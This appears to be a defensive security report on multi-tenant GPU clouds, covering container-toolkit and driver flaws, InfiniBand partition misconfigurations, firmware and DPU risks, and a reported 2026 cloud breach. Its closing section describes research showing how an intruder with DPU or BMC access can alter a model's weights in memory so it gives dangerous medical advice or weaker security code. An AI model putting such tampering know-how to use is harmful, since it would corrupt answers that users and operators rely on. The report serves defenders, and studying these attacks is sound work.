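NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds a second piece of privileged software. Tenants normally leave the driver's libraries out of their container images (the packaged files from which containers start) because the libraries have to match the host's driver version. Instead, the toolkit's helper program, which runs on the host with elevated privileges, adds the libraries and device files as each container starts.

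CVE-2025-23266, which the security firm Wiz named NVIDIAScape, let a malicious tenant image run code as root on the host because the helper accepted settings from the image. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit by no longer passing those settings to the helper.

Nanos and colleagues still found vulnerable versions in 2026. At several providers, their test image escaped from its container and gained root on the underlying machine. That machine was a virtual machine, so the test did not reach other tenants, and the auditors did not try to go further. The result shows the benefit of a second barrier when the operator has missed a patch. Their summary also lists break-outs from virtual machines, but this test is evidence only about containers.

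How much a virtual machine helps depends on how it gets its GPU. If the hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, the ordinary driver runs inside that machine, and a flaw in the driver exposes the tenant's own kernel rather than the host's. If several virtual machines share a GPU through NVIDIA's vGPU software, the Virtual GPU Manager on the host again has to handle requests from tenants.

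That program has had its own flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a memory error that a malicious virtual machine could trigger, possibly allowing it to run code. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23290* (2025) describes a milder flaw, through which one virtual machine could read GPU measurements that partly reflected the work of others. An earlier flaw, described in GCVE's *CVE-2024-0085*, let unprivileged users carry out privileged operations on the host until NVIDIA fixed it in versions 13.11, 16.6 and 17.2. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed each flaw.

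Tenants who share a GPU may also share its memory chips. In July 2025, researchers demonstrated GPUHammer, a version of the Rowhammer attack, in which repeatedly accessing one part of a memory chip changes bits in another. GPUHammer could make an AI model on the GPU less accurate. According to The Hacker News' *GPU Security*, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on system-level error correction and noted that the risk varies with the device and its settings.

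Operators have to stop all work on a server's GPUs, including any synchronous job, before replacing the driver, so they need to plan patches. Nanos and colleagues advise providers to join an NVIDIA programme that gives them confidential notice of flaws before publication. Providers can then test the new driver, warn their tenants and be ready to install the fix when the flaw becomes public.

### The NHN Cloud breach

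On 6 December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud disclosed a breach at its Gwangju data centre, the country's National AI Data Center, which serves about 200 institutions and companies. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026) quotes the company's notice, which confirms that an outsider gained unauthorised access and installed malicious code. The first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to enter a container, and some customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor later communicated with outside machines. NHN had found no leak of personal information when it published the notice.

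Reports differ on whether other customer data was exposed. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NHN said the attack had exposed the content of services on the affected servers. The Chinese news report *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (东方财富网, 2026) describes that content as at risk of exposure. An affected customer would be wise to assume that the attacker could read whatever was on its server, because whoever controls a hypervisor can normally read the memory of its virtual machines.

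NHN blocked two outside addresses, isolated the machines the attacker had passed through, and revoked credentials that might have leaked. It also shut down the API of an operations-management tool that the attacker had compromised. The company reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency, began notifying affected customers individually, and asked them to search their network records for the two addresses.

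NHN has not identified the flaw or given the driver version, the number of customers affected or the attacker's identity, according to 东方财富网. KBY Technologies says NHN also has not explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors, and has not connected the breach with the Container Toolkit. Other providers therefore can't yet check whether they have the same weakness.

The missing route matters because the best repair depends on how the attacker reached the hypervisors. The driver flaw may have given the attacker direct control of the host, in which case a new driver or a stronger barrier around the container would help most. Alternatively, the attacker may have found credentials in or near the container and used the operations tool to install malware on the hypervisors. A new driver would then block the initial entry but not the use of the tool, so it would be better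 to keep tenants' containers from reaching management tools. NHN's decision to shut down the tool fits the second explanation, although a cautious provider might have done the same in either case.

Until NHN says more, other operators can update the drivers on shared hosts first, review who may start containers there, and look for unexpected outbound traffic since 29 November. Outbound rules would help if the provider enforces them on a switch or gateway, because an intruder who controls the hypervisor may be able to bypass any rule enforced on the same machine.

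### One tenant per machine

The simplest defense against container and driver flaws is to give each server to only one tenant. An attacker who breaks out of a container then finds only the same tenant's work on the server, and tenants no longer share GPU memory. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier AI developers rent bare-metal clusters partly for security. This costs almost nothing extra for large training jobs, which fill whole servers anyway, but it is expensive for small users. At the 2024 price of $270,000 for an eight-GPU server, a tenant that needs one GPU would leave about $236,000 of hardware idle.

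Even with a server each, tenants of the same provider usually still share:

- the front-end switches
- the interconnect switches
- the storage system and the network that leads to it
- the management network, and the tools that install and update servers
- the monitoring system
- the provider's staff and their credentials
- the server itself over time, since the next tenant gets the same BMC, DPU and firmware

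The auditors saw other tenants' information in six ways, all of which could have worked even if each tenant had whole servers to itself. Dedicated servers would have removed one danger in the vCluster case, but the agents on those servers would still have been open to the internet. Dedicated servers might have made little difference in the NHN breach if the attacker did use the operations tool, because a provider normally uses such tools to manage many customers' machines.

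Bare metal also gives the tenant more control over the hardware. A tenant with root may be able to reach the DPU that enforces the provider's network rules, or alter firmware that the next tenant will inherit. A provider can reduce this risk by running one large virtual machine on each server, which keeps the tenant away from some of the hardware and lets the provider enforce rules in the hypervisor. But the provider then has to maintain the hypervisor, and the tenant has to trust it.

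A dedicated server is a good default for outside customers with valuable models, as long as the networks, storage and management tools are separate too. vCluster suggests trying to reach another tenant's machines from inside one tenant's environment, an easy test that few teams seem to run. An engineer should repeat it on every network the tenant can use, including the interconnect, where an ordinary firewall test may miss an open path.

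Sharing servers may be reasonable inside one company. vCluster considers its shared mode acceptable for internal teams, who have less reason to attack one another than strangers do. But an intruder who takes over one researcher's job gets that researcher's access. An AI developer might let two small experiments share a server but run any job that loads its most valuable weights on servers where no other team can start a container.

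## High-speed interconnects that bypass the operating system

Even if a firewall on two GPU servers blocks every connection an engineer tests between them, one server may still be able to write into the other's memory. The firewall works inside the operating system, and remote direct memory access (RDMA) transfers bypass the operating system. Tenants sharing an interconnect therefore depend on the checks in network cards and switches, and on the people who configure them.

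### One remote write

Suppose a program on server A needs to put a result into the memory of a program on server B. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *NeVerMore*, a security study of RDMA, describe the checks that the receiving card makes. The whole transfer goes roughly as follows:

1. The program on B registers a region of its memory with the network card. Registration produces a remote key, a number that a sender must present to use that memory.
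2. Each program asks its card for an endpoint called a queue pair, which is roughly RDMA's version of a socket. The programs exchange connection details, and B's program sends A's the memory address and the remote key.
3. A's program places a write request in a queue that its card can read directly. The card fetches the data and sends it with the number of the receiving connection, a sequence number, the memory address and the remote key.
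4. B's card checks that the packet is undamaged, that the connection exists, and that the sequence number is the one it expects. It then checks that this connection may use this key to write to this address.
5. The card writes the data into memory. B's processor takes no part, and B's program gets no notice that the data has arrived.

Either end of the transfer can be GPU memory, so gradients can move from one GPU to another without passing through the host's main memory.

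With an ordinary connection, the kernel handles the data at both ends, so a firewall or security agent has several chances to inspect it. With RDMA, the kernel usually helps only with the first two steps. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the driver normally checks permissions when a program asks for an endpoint, and the program then communicates with the network card directly.

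| Point on the path | Ordinary connection | RDMA write |
|---|---|---|
| Program sets up the connection | Kernel takes part, and an agent can record it | Kernel driver takes part, and an agent can record it |
| Program sends data | Host firewall and agent can inspect it | Card reads it straight from memory |
| Data crosses the network | Switches and firewall appliances can filter it | Switches can check a few header fields; an appliance would add delay |
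| Data arrives | Host firewall and agent can inspect it | Card checks the numbers and writes to memory |

A host agent may therefore detect that a program opened an endpoint but not what the program did with it. Xing and Hsu add that RDMA systems can't produce audit trails, so a security team also lacks the connection records it would normally consult after a break-in.

### The subnet manager and its keys

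InfiniBand has a central controller called the subnet manager. It discovers every card and switch, gives each one an address, calculates the routes, and configures the hardware to control which devices may communicate. It is similar to the software-defined network controllers that cloud engineers know, but it sends its commands over the same network as the tenants' traffic. Oracle writes that InfiniBand's designers had in mind machines with many users but a single, trusted administration.

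The hardware relies on several kinds of key:

| Key | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Partition key (P_Key) | Which devices may exchange packets |
| Management key (M_Key) | Who may change a device's settings |
| Queue key (Q_Key) | Whose messages an endpoint accepts when it has no fixed connection |
| Memory keys (L_Key and R_Key) | Which local and remote programs may use a region of memory |
| Subnet manager key (SM_Key) | Which standby controller may take over |
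| Subnet administration key (SA_Key) | Who may make sensitive requests to the controller's information service |

InfiniBand keys are access tokens and play no part in cryptography, according to the security guide from NVIDIA, which makes InfiniBand equipment. A network card compares the number in a packet with the number it holds, and drops the packet if they differ. It doesn't encrypt anything with either number, so anyone who can read the packets can read the data and tokens inside them. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020) warned in *sRDMA* that an eavesdropper on such a network could also alter packets in transit. NVIDIA's guide is more accurate than its post about new security settings, which describes tenants on a shared InfiniBand network as "cryptographically" separated.

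A partition key has 16 bits. The lower 15 identify the partition, and the top bit is 1 for a full member and 0 for a limited member. Two devices can communicate if the lower 15 bits of their keys match and at least one is a full member, so two limited members of the same partition can't communicate.

The partition keys 0xffff and 0x7fff both refer to the default partition, which every InfiniBand network has, because their lower 15 bits are the same. The top bit is one in 0xffff, which marks a full member, and zero in 0x7fff, which marks a limited member. In a safe arrangement, the subnet manager is a full member and every tenant's server is a limited one, so each server can reach the manager but not the other servers. If the tenants' servers are full members too, the default partition connects them all, whatever other partitions the provider has created.

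Partition checks also don't cover subnet management packets, which the manager uses to discover and configure devices, so the management key has to protect those. How well it does so depends on the protection level. At level 0, any machine can read a device's settings, including the management key. Level 1 hides the key but still lets any machine read the other settings. At levels 2 and 3, the device rejects every request that lacks the key.

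Another setting, the lease period, determines how long the protection lasts if the subnet manager stops responding. When a device receives a wrong key, it notifies the manager and waits. If the manager doesn't answer before the lease expires, the device stops requiring the key so that a replacement manager can take control. A lease of zero never expires, which is safer against an intruder but makes it more important to back up the keys.

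### Two clusters with open default partitions

Nanos and colleagues audited GPU clouds and found two clusters where tenants still belonged to the default partition. They needed only a standard package of InfiniBand diagnostic tools to discover this, and one provider had already installed it.

On the first cluster, the provider gave the tenant a new partition key, 0xa601, but left the default key, 0xffff, active. When the auditors queried the subnet manager's information service, they saw 532 hostnames and endpoints, including names that revealed other customers and internal partitions. They stopped there and told the provider to delete the default partition key and change the SA_Key. The provider's marketing team later said that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. The team also asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or rephrase the published finding, but SemiAnalysis declined.

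Deleting the default key needs some care, because the subnet manager uses the default partition to reach every device. Oracle keeps its customers' servers in that partition as limited members, so the practical fix is probably to remove 0xffff from tenants' servers and leave them 0x7fff. But a limited member can still query the manager and might have obtained the list of names anyway. The provider therefore also has to restrict what the information service returns to an ordinary server, for example by requiring the SA_Key for sensitive requests.

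On the second cluster, the unfinished one with the shared root SSH key, the auditors' four servers were full members of both their own partition and the default one. The servers could not ping one another over InfiniBand, yet the diagnostic tools found 80 nodes on the network. The provider had also not set a management key, and had to correct the InfiniBand configuration before the auditors could run their tests.

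Limited membership alone would probably not have hidden those 80 nodes either, because tools that map an InfiniBand network generally use subnet management packets, which are exempt from partition checks. To hide them, the provider would also need a management key at level 2 or 3, or a card setting called the SMP firewall, which stops a server from sending or receiving these packets.

The auditors reported seeing names and addresses on these two networks, but not other tenants' data. However, full membership in the default partition removes the main barrier between tenants and leaves them relying on connection numbers and memory keys.

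Partition numbers may also be written with or without the membership bit, which is the top bit. The first provider's 0xa601 includes it, so the partition itself is number 0x2601. Nanos and colleagues give the second provider's partitions as 0x7001 and 0x7fff, without the bit, although the servers were full members of both. An engineer who compares two configuration files without clearing the top bit may count one partition as two.

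### What a root user can change

A provider needs to know which of these protections a bare-metal tenant with root can defeat. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* says that such a tenant cannot defeat any of the keys, because the card or switch enforces them in hardware. It also says that the GUID, an identifier built into every device, makes impersonation "nearly impossible".

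When Oracle prepared to rent out InfiniBand clusters, it found that a tenant with root can change the GUID on a card. The subnet manager assigns cards to partitions by GUID, so a tenant who copied another customer's GUID might join that customer's partition. At best, the manager would detect the duplicate and disable both cards, which would disconnect the other customer too. NVIDIA acknowledges in its own guide that an untrusted card could report a false GUID or even identify itself as a switch.

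The remedy is to give the subnet manager a file that lists which device should be at the other end of every cable. Oracle records the GUIDs while testing each rack in the factory, and its software later builds the file from that inventory. If the wrong GUID appears at a switch port, the manager disables only that port, and the device the GUID belongs to keeps working.

Oracle has added several other protections:

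- The switch checks partition keys as well as the card, and the card accepts only signed firmware.
- Every device has its own management key, which the subnet manager replaces daily.
- Oracle turns on the SMP firewall before handing over a server, and locks the setting with a private key that the tenant doesn't have.
- The subnet manager's card limits how many requests it accepts from each server, so that a tenant can't overwhelm the manager.

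NVIDIA's claim that a root user can't turn off the hardware's checks is therefore reasonable for a cluster with all these protections, but not for one with default settings. The claim also doesn't cover attacks that get past the checks while they are on, which academic researchers have found. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that the protections in InfiniBand and RoCE were not enough against attackers on the network or on the connected machines. The attacks included packet injection and unauthorised memory access.

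*NeVerMore* went further by showing that an attacker may not need root. In its first scenario, an ordinary user who shares a server and its network card with the victim could inject packets into the victim's connections, including the kernel's, and so gain unauthorised access to remote storage. In the second, the attacker is an administrator on a different machine, and the link between the victim's machines is unencrypted. Neither attacker could eavesdrop on existing connections.

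The risk depends on whether users share servers or partitions. If a tenant has whole servers and a properly closed partition, the first attacker would have to be one of the tenant's own users, and the partition should keep out an administrator from another tenant. Researchers at an AI developer often share both servers and partitions, so both scenarios apply. The first scenario assumes that no virtualisation separates the two users on the card. A company that lets small experiments share a server could therefore give each experiment its own virtual card, or allow RDMA only for jobs that have the server to themselves.

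Before publication, Taranov and colleagues reported the weaknesses to Broadcom, Intel, Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA), and the working group for the affected storage protocol. They asked storage developers to authenticate each message and to cancel memory registrations as soon as a transfer ends. They also asked hardware vendors to add the sender's connection number to each packet, which currently has only the receiver's.

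Both ends of a connection would have to support a change to the packet format, so an operator shouldn't assume that a firmware update has fixed the underlying problem. NVIDIA's guide still describes tokens that the hardware compares without cryptography. It would be sensible to ask the card's vendor which of the reported flaws it has fixed on that model, and to design the cluster as though the protocol's weakness remains.

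### Boundaries on RoCE, Slingshot and NVLink

Because RoCE runs over Ethernet, a cloud network engineer can use familiar controls in the switches. On Oracle's RoCE clusters, a server can't use the interconnect until it has authenticated through 802.1X, the standard many offices use to admit laptops to a network. The switch port then joins the server to the right cluster. The systems that make this decision are on a separate network that the tenant can't reach.

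HPE's Slingshot connects many of the world's leading supercomputers. Each job gets a numbered virtual network, and the switch can refuse any packet unless the sending and receiving network cards both have access to that network. A driver on the server decides which users may use which virtual network, based on their Linux user and group numbers. This works when administrators control those numbers, but a tenant who is root inside a container may be able to choose any user or group number, much as an intruder can with NFS.

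Friese and colleagues changed the driver to identify the container by its network namespace, a label that the kernel assigns and that programs in the container can't alter. The driver checks access only when a program opens an endpoint, so a program that is still running can keep using its old virtual network after its permission ends. To prevent this, their system gives containers at most 30 seconds to shut down, and waits more than 30 seconds before giving the same network number to another job.

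NVLink connects a much smaller group of accelerators. If a tenant rents a whole eight-GPU server, no other tenant shares its NVLink. A rack of 72 GPUs can hold more than one tenant, so the provider's management software has to divide the rack correctly.

| Interconnect | Who sets the boundary | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand | Subnet manager; cards and switches enforce it | The keys provide none |
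| RoCE | Provider's switch configuration | IPsec, if the card can encrypt fast enough |
| Slingshot | Switches for each virtual network; the server's driver for each user | HPE describes a scheme with scalable keys; check the support on each card |
| NVLink | Provider's choice of which GPUs to connect | In hardware, on Blackwell and later accelerators |
| Ultra Ethernet | A management service that decides who gets the shared key | Optional, as part of the transport |

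### Encryption at interconnect speed

Unlike access tokens, encryption would protect data from someone who can read traffic on a cable or switch. But a server with several terabits per second of network capacity can't encrypt that much traffic on its main processors, so the network cards have to do it. Broadcom (2026) lists built-in encryption among the features of its Thor Ultra network card, which supports RoCE. IPsec, the long-established standard for encrypting IP traffic, can protect RoCE against an administrator on another machine. But it didn't stop the local user in *NeVerMore*, because the card encrypted that user's packets like everyone else's.

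Ultra Ethernet is a newer design for AI and supercomputing networks. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium published the first version in June 2025, and its *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) describe a July 2026 update. According to HPE, about 75 percent of the transport protocol draws on Slingshot. Research on older networks also influenced the design, as the designers studied *ReDMArk* and *sRDMA*.

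*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes an optional security layer in which a management service gives the same 256-bit key to every network card in a group called a secure domain. The cards use the key with AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and detects tampering. Switches don't get the key, but they can still mark packets to warn of congestion. The operator can create one domain for many jobs or a separate domain for each.

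As with Slurm's MUNGE key, an intruder who extracts the shared key from one card could probably read or forge traffic anywhere in the domain. Smaller domains limit the damage, and at a minimum, two tenants should not share a domain.

The cards also use up keys quickly. Depending on the security assumptions, one key can safely encrypt between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets. At full speed, a 400-gigabit card sends about 12.2 million 4,096-byte packets a second, so it would reach the lower limit in 11 seconds and the upper one in about 33 minutes. That is too fast for anyone to rotate keys by hand, so the design lets cards derive new keys automatically as their packet counts rise.

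Hardware for encrypting this traffic is still new. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* describes chip designs from Rambus that encrypt at up to 1.6 terabits per second. That figure is a vendor's specification for a component and doesn't measure how much encryption would slow a training job.

NVLink encryption is part of confidential computing, a mode that aims to stop even the provider's hypervisor from reading a tenant's data. According to a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the company's Hopper accelerators could not encrypt NVLink traffic in their multi-GPU secure mode. The next generation, Blackwell, has the necessary hardware, and one user in the thread confirms that the encryption works on servers with eight B200s.

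*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work on one eight-GPU B200 server with confidential computing on and off. With it on, well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed, while poorly suited software or workloads lost 30 to 40 percent. Training on all eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 percent, roughly the equivalent of one GPU, entirely because communication between the GPUs was encrypted. Confidential computing also blocks a feature that lets the NVLink switch send one message to several GPUs at once, so software that uses this feature has to send the data another way.

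NVIDIA's own inference tests are consistent with this. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, but the measured losses on a server with the newer B300 accelerators range from 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the load.

Neither test covered RDMA between servers, so a developer can't use these figures to predict the overhead for a job on thousands of GPUs. NVLink encryption also covers only traffic within the NVLink domain. On Blackwell, the encrypted group has at most eight GPUs, and gradients sent to another server need separate protection. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a larger group in the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which confidential computing covers 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Traffic between these racks still needs its own encryption. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that partners would start selling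 Rubin products in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

For now, a developer who distrusts the provider's network has to choose between encrypting traffic, where the hardware supports it, and renting a cluster whose interconnect nobody else uses. The dedicated cluster may be cheaper for a large training run, but it doesn't protect against the provider's own staff.

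### Congestion between tenants

A tenant can harm its neighbours without reading or changing their data. On an ordinary network, a switch that receives too much traffic drops some packets, and it can drop them from tenants using more than their fair share. InfiniBand and most RoCE networks are lossless, so a congested switch makes senders wait instead. This avoids slow retransmissions, but the switch can't drop packets from a tenant that is using too much bandwidth, and the waiting can spread to other switches.

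Snyder, Lebeck and Zhuo, in *RDMA Congestion Control*, tested what a tenant could gain by evading the rules that slow senders down. On a small RoCE cluster with 100-gigabit cards, one sender took 72 percent of a link that it should have shared equally with another. In a simulated data centre, the slowest small transfers took several times longer than usual for users who followed the rules. The cards were NVIDIA's ConnectX-5, which are several generations old, so the numbers may differ on current hardware.

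A synchronous job is especially sensitive to this. If a worker's share of a link falls from 50 to 28 percent, its transfers take about 1.8 times as long. If the job normally spends a fifth of each step waiting for the network, each step would then take about 16 percent longer, and every GPU in the job would lose that time, including those that don't use the congested link.

One defence is to limit each sender's total rate to each destination, however many connections it opens. Snyder and colleagues found that this stopped some of the abuse but slowed short transfers, which benefit from starting at full speed. A tenant with many servers could still get around the limit by changing which pairs of servers communicate, and the paper offers no complete solution.

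A provider can avoid much of the problem by placing large jobs so that they don't share links with other tenants, which also tends to make the jobs faster. It can also watch for switch ports where senders often have to wait, and investigate when one tenant is usually responsible. Ultra Ethernet may help in the longer term. It recovers quickly from lost packets, so it doesn't need a lossless network, and its switches could go back to dropping traffic when necessary.

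### What a cloud network engineer can reuse

An engineer who has divided a cloud network into zones can plan partitions the same way, with one for each tenant or sensitive job. The membership bit will be new to them, as will the management packets that aren't subject to partitions. Experience with host firewalls and packet capture is less useful, because RDMA traffic bypasses the places where those tools work.

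Inventory skills are more valuable in GPU clusters than in a cloud fleet, where a wrong serial number is usually a nuisance. On an InfiniBand network with a fixed topology file, the subnet manager may not connect a server if a technician replaces its card without updating the inventory. Oracle automated the whole process, from installing racks to returning faulty parts. A smaller provider could start by making the inventory update a required step in every repair.

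Automated configuration tests also apply to InfiniBand. Oracle regularly compares the partitions in its records with those in the subnet manager, and raises an alert when a switch drops packets with the wrong partition key. NVIDIA admits that operators underuse InfiniBand's security features because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. NVIDIA's management software now includes three ready-made security profiles and a check that scores the network's health.

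The "Bare Metal Cloud" profile turns on partitions, but only "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" fully protects the management keys, so it is the better choice when outside tenants have root. NVIDIA's description of the secured profile doesn't list the SMP firewall or the topology file, so an engineer should check those separately.

The test from inside a tenant's environment also works here, using the standard InfiniBand diagnostic tools instead of an ordinary connection attempt. The tenant's servers should reach one another over RDMA, and no one else's servers should be visible. The cluster with 80 visible nodes failed both checks. The test takes minutes, so a provider can run it before each handover and whenever someone replaces a card or changes a partition.

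## Accelerator firmware and the life of a server

When a tenant gives back a bare-metal server, the provider normally erases the disks and installs a fresh operating system. This removes almost anything the tenant left in files, but not changes to firmware, the software that runs a hardware device and is usually stored in a memory chip on that device. A GPU server has dozens of devices with firmware. Some are complete computers, and an intruder who controls one may be able to read or change the next tenant's work.

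### The computers inside a server

| Component | What its own software does | Does reinstalling the operating system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Startup firmware (UEFI) | Starts the main processors and loads the operating system | No |
| BMC | Powers, monitors and reinstalls the server remotely | No |
| GPU controllers | Start the GPU, manage it and check signatures | Partly |
| NVLink switches | Carry traffic between GPUs | No |
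| Network cards | Send RDMA traffic and check its keys | No |
| DPU | Enforces the provider's network rules, using its own copy of Linux | No |
| Solid-state drives | Decide where data goes on the memory chips | No |

GPUs are a partial exception because some of their firmware arrives with the driver. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes three small processors inside each NVIDIA H100, which makes 24 in a server with eight GPUs. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware that follows. The GPU System Processor sets up the rest of the chip and manages its resources. The Secure Processor handles tasks such as erasing memory.

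Each time the GPU starts, the driver sends it a fresh copy of the System Processor's firmware, and the Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before it runs. Installing a new operating system with a new driver therefore replaces this firmware, but the GPU's startup code, the VBIOS, stays on the card.

The BMC is a more attractive target because it can install firmware on other parts of the server even when the server is off. NVIDIA's security researchers examined BMC firmware used in data centres, found 18 flaws and wrote nine working exploits. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that an intruder in an unprotected BMC can gain lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet.

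An inventory should list every device's serial number, firmware version and security mode. Ordinary patch scanners run inside the operating system and may be able to read only part of this. They can usually read a network card's firmware version, but they generally can't read the BMC's software in the same detail. One low-rated provider in the SemiAnalysis audit failed a check because its network card firmware was out of date. Devices also report their own version numbers, so altered firmware can report the right number.

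### From delivery to disposal

The checks start when the server arrives. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. The receiving team can compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's shipping records, verify any certificates built into the parts, and install approved firmware before connecting the server to anything valuable.

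The next safeguard is measured boot. Before each piece of startup software runs, the one before it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The server's trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip, combines the fingerprint with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next component)

Software can add to this value but can't set it to a chosen number, so malware that starts late can't erase the evidence of what ran earlier. Secure boot, which many cloud engineers know better, refuses to run software without a valid signature. An old version with a known flaw may still have one, but measured boot would record that the server had run it.

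For attestation, a central service sends the server a random number. The TPM signs that number together with its recorded values, using a key that never leaves the chip. The service checks the signature and compares the values with an approved list. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer.

Much of the work is maintaining the list. Every legitimate firmware update changes the expected values, so if an engineer updates the servers but forgets the list, healthy machines will fail the check. In a training cluster, that could keep out a spare when a stopped job needs it. Engineers can avoid this by updating one test server first and recording its new values. The TPM mainly covers the software that starts the host, so GPUs, DPUs and BMCs need to supply their own signed evidence, and support for this varies by model.

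A server that passes can receive its identity certificate and join the scheduler, while one that fails should go to a separate repair network. The evidence dates from the server's last start, so after a 54-day run it may be 54 days old and can't rule out an intrusion since then.

Repairs are frequent in large clusters, and a replacement part may have spent months in a warehouse with old firmware or have come from another customer's machine. It makes sense to repeat the checks used for new deliveries before a repaired server rejoins a job.

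Before a server moves to another tenant, the provider should erase GPU memory, restore the startup settings, change the BMC passwords, rewrite or verify the firmware, and repeat attestation. Eclypsium, which sells hardware and firmware security software, lists checking firmware between jobs on shared machines as one of the difficulties of running AI data centres. When disposing of a server, the owner revokes its certificates, removes passwords and network settings from its BMC and DPU, and deals with the drives.

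Customers of a large cloud rarely saw any of this. The table shows who does it now.

| Stage | Virtual server in a large cloud | Bare metal from a GPU cloud provider | Developer's own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery checks | Provider, unseen | Provider; tenant can ask for records | Developer |
| Measured boot | Provider, unseen, for the host | Provider sets it up; tenant may be able to read the results | Developer |
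| Attestation | Provider for the host; customer may check its own virtual machine | Provider, and ideally the tenant too | Developer |
| Admission | Provider, unseen, for the host | Provider for hardware; tenant for its own scheduler | Developer |
| Repair | Provider, mostly unseen | Provider; tenant should recheck the server | Developer and its suppliers |
| Transfer | Provider, unseen | Provider; next tenant can ask for records | Developer, between teams |
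| Disposal | Provider, unseen | Provider | Developer |

An engineer who moves to a developer with its own data centre becomes responsible for everything in the last column. Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* suggests running the company's checks before installation, between large training runs and at disposal. Those times make sense with any tool, because the server is idle anyway.

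### When the tenant can reach the firewall

Many bare-metal providers enforce each tenant's firewall rules and virtual network on a DPU. This works only if a tenant with root on the server can't also get into the DPU.

NVIDIA's BlueField DPU has its own Arm processors, memory, Linux installation and BMC. By default it runs in host-trusted mode, which assumes that the server's administrator is honest. In a company data centre, the same team may well run both the server and the card. But Nanos and colleagues point out that on bare metal the administrator is the tenant, whom the firewall is supposed to contain.

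In host-trusted mode, the server has a private link to the DPU called RShim, which NVIDIA's documentation says can be used to restart the DPU's processors and install a complete new system on the card. A malicious tenant could use that access to remove the provider's network rules or leave altered software for the next tenant. The auditors checked for the link at only a few providers and found it open on at least one server.

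Flaws in the cards themselves may add to the danger. CVE-2025-23299, a memory error in a management interface of BlueField and ConnectX cards, could let a highly privileged local user run code, and a bare-metal tenant already has high privileges on the server. NVIDIA's advisory does not connect the flaw with RShim.

Zero-trust mode treats the server as untrusted. It disables RShim, restricts firmware installation from the server, and stops the server from taking control of the DPU's ports. The DPU looks like an ordinary network card to the tenant. The provider then has to manage the DPU through its separate management port, so a small provider that has always installed DPU software from the server may need new tools before it can switch.

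Nanos and colleagues recommend reflashing the card between tenants, which means writing a known good copy of the firmware and operating system over whatever is there. This is necessary because changing the mode doesn't undo an earlier tenant's alterations. The provider should reflash from the management network while no tenant has access, then select zero-trust mode and restart the server. Reflashing through the host would require reopening the link the provider is trying to close, and someone could forget to close it again.

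A tenant can check from its own server whether RShim is present, but it can't easily tell whether the provider reflashed the card, so it should ask for the provider's record of reflashing.

### The October 2026 demonstration

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of how an intruder in the infrastructure a model runs on could change its answers. NVIDIA was a partner in the work, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). CNN had exclusive early access to the research, and Lyngaas (2026) reported it the same day in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

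The attack requires access that an ordinary user would not have. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's report, the attacker needs access to a DPU or BMC on a machine whose relevant protections are off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

The researchers remotely changed a model's weights. In one case, the model then gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Such an attack can take less than a minute, and users notice nothing, according to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*.

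Operators often check a model file's hash before loading it. The check confirms that the file is intact, but an intruder can still change the copy in memory afterwards. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls this an "integrity gap". The same gap applies to system prompts and to adapters, the small sets of extra weights that customise a model.

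A narrow change would be hard to spot. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) gives another example from the report, a coding model that becomes more likely to weaken security certificate checks. Random damage is often much more obvious. Osborne describes University of Toronto research in which flipping one bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent, a drop that almost any test would catch.

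An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this kind of attack. One such protection is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can use. The demonstration doesn't contradict this reply, because it depended on protections being off. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and judged them credible. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

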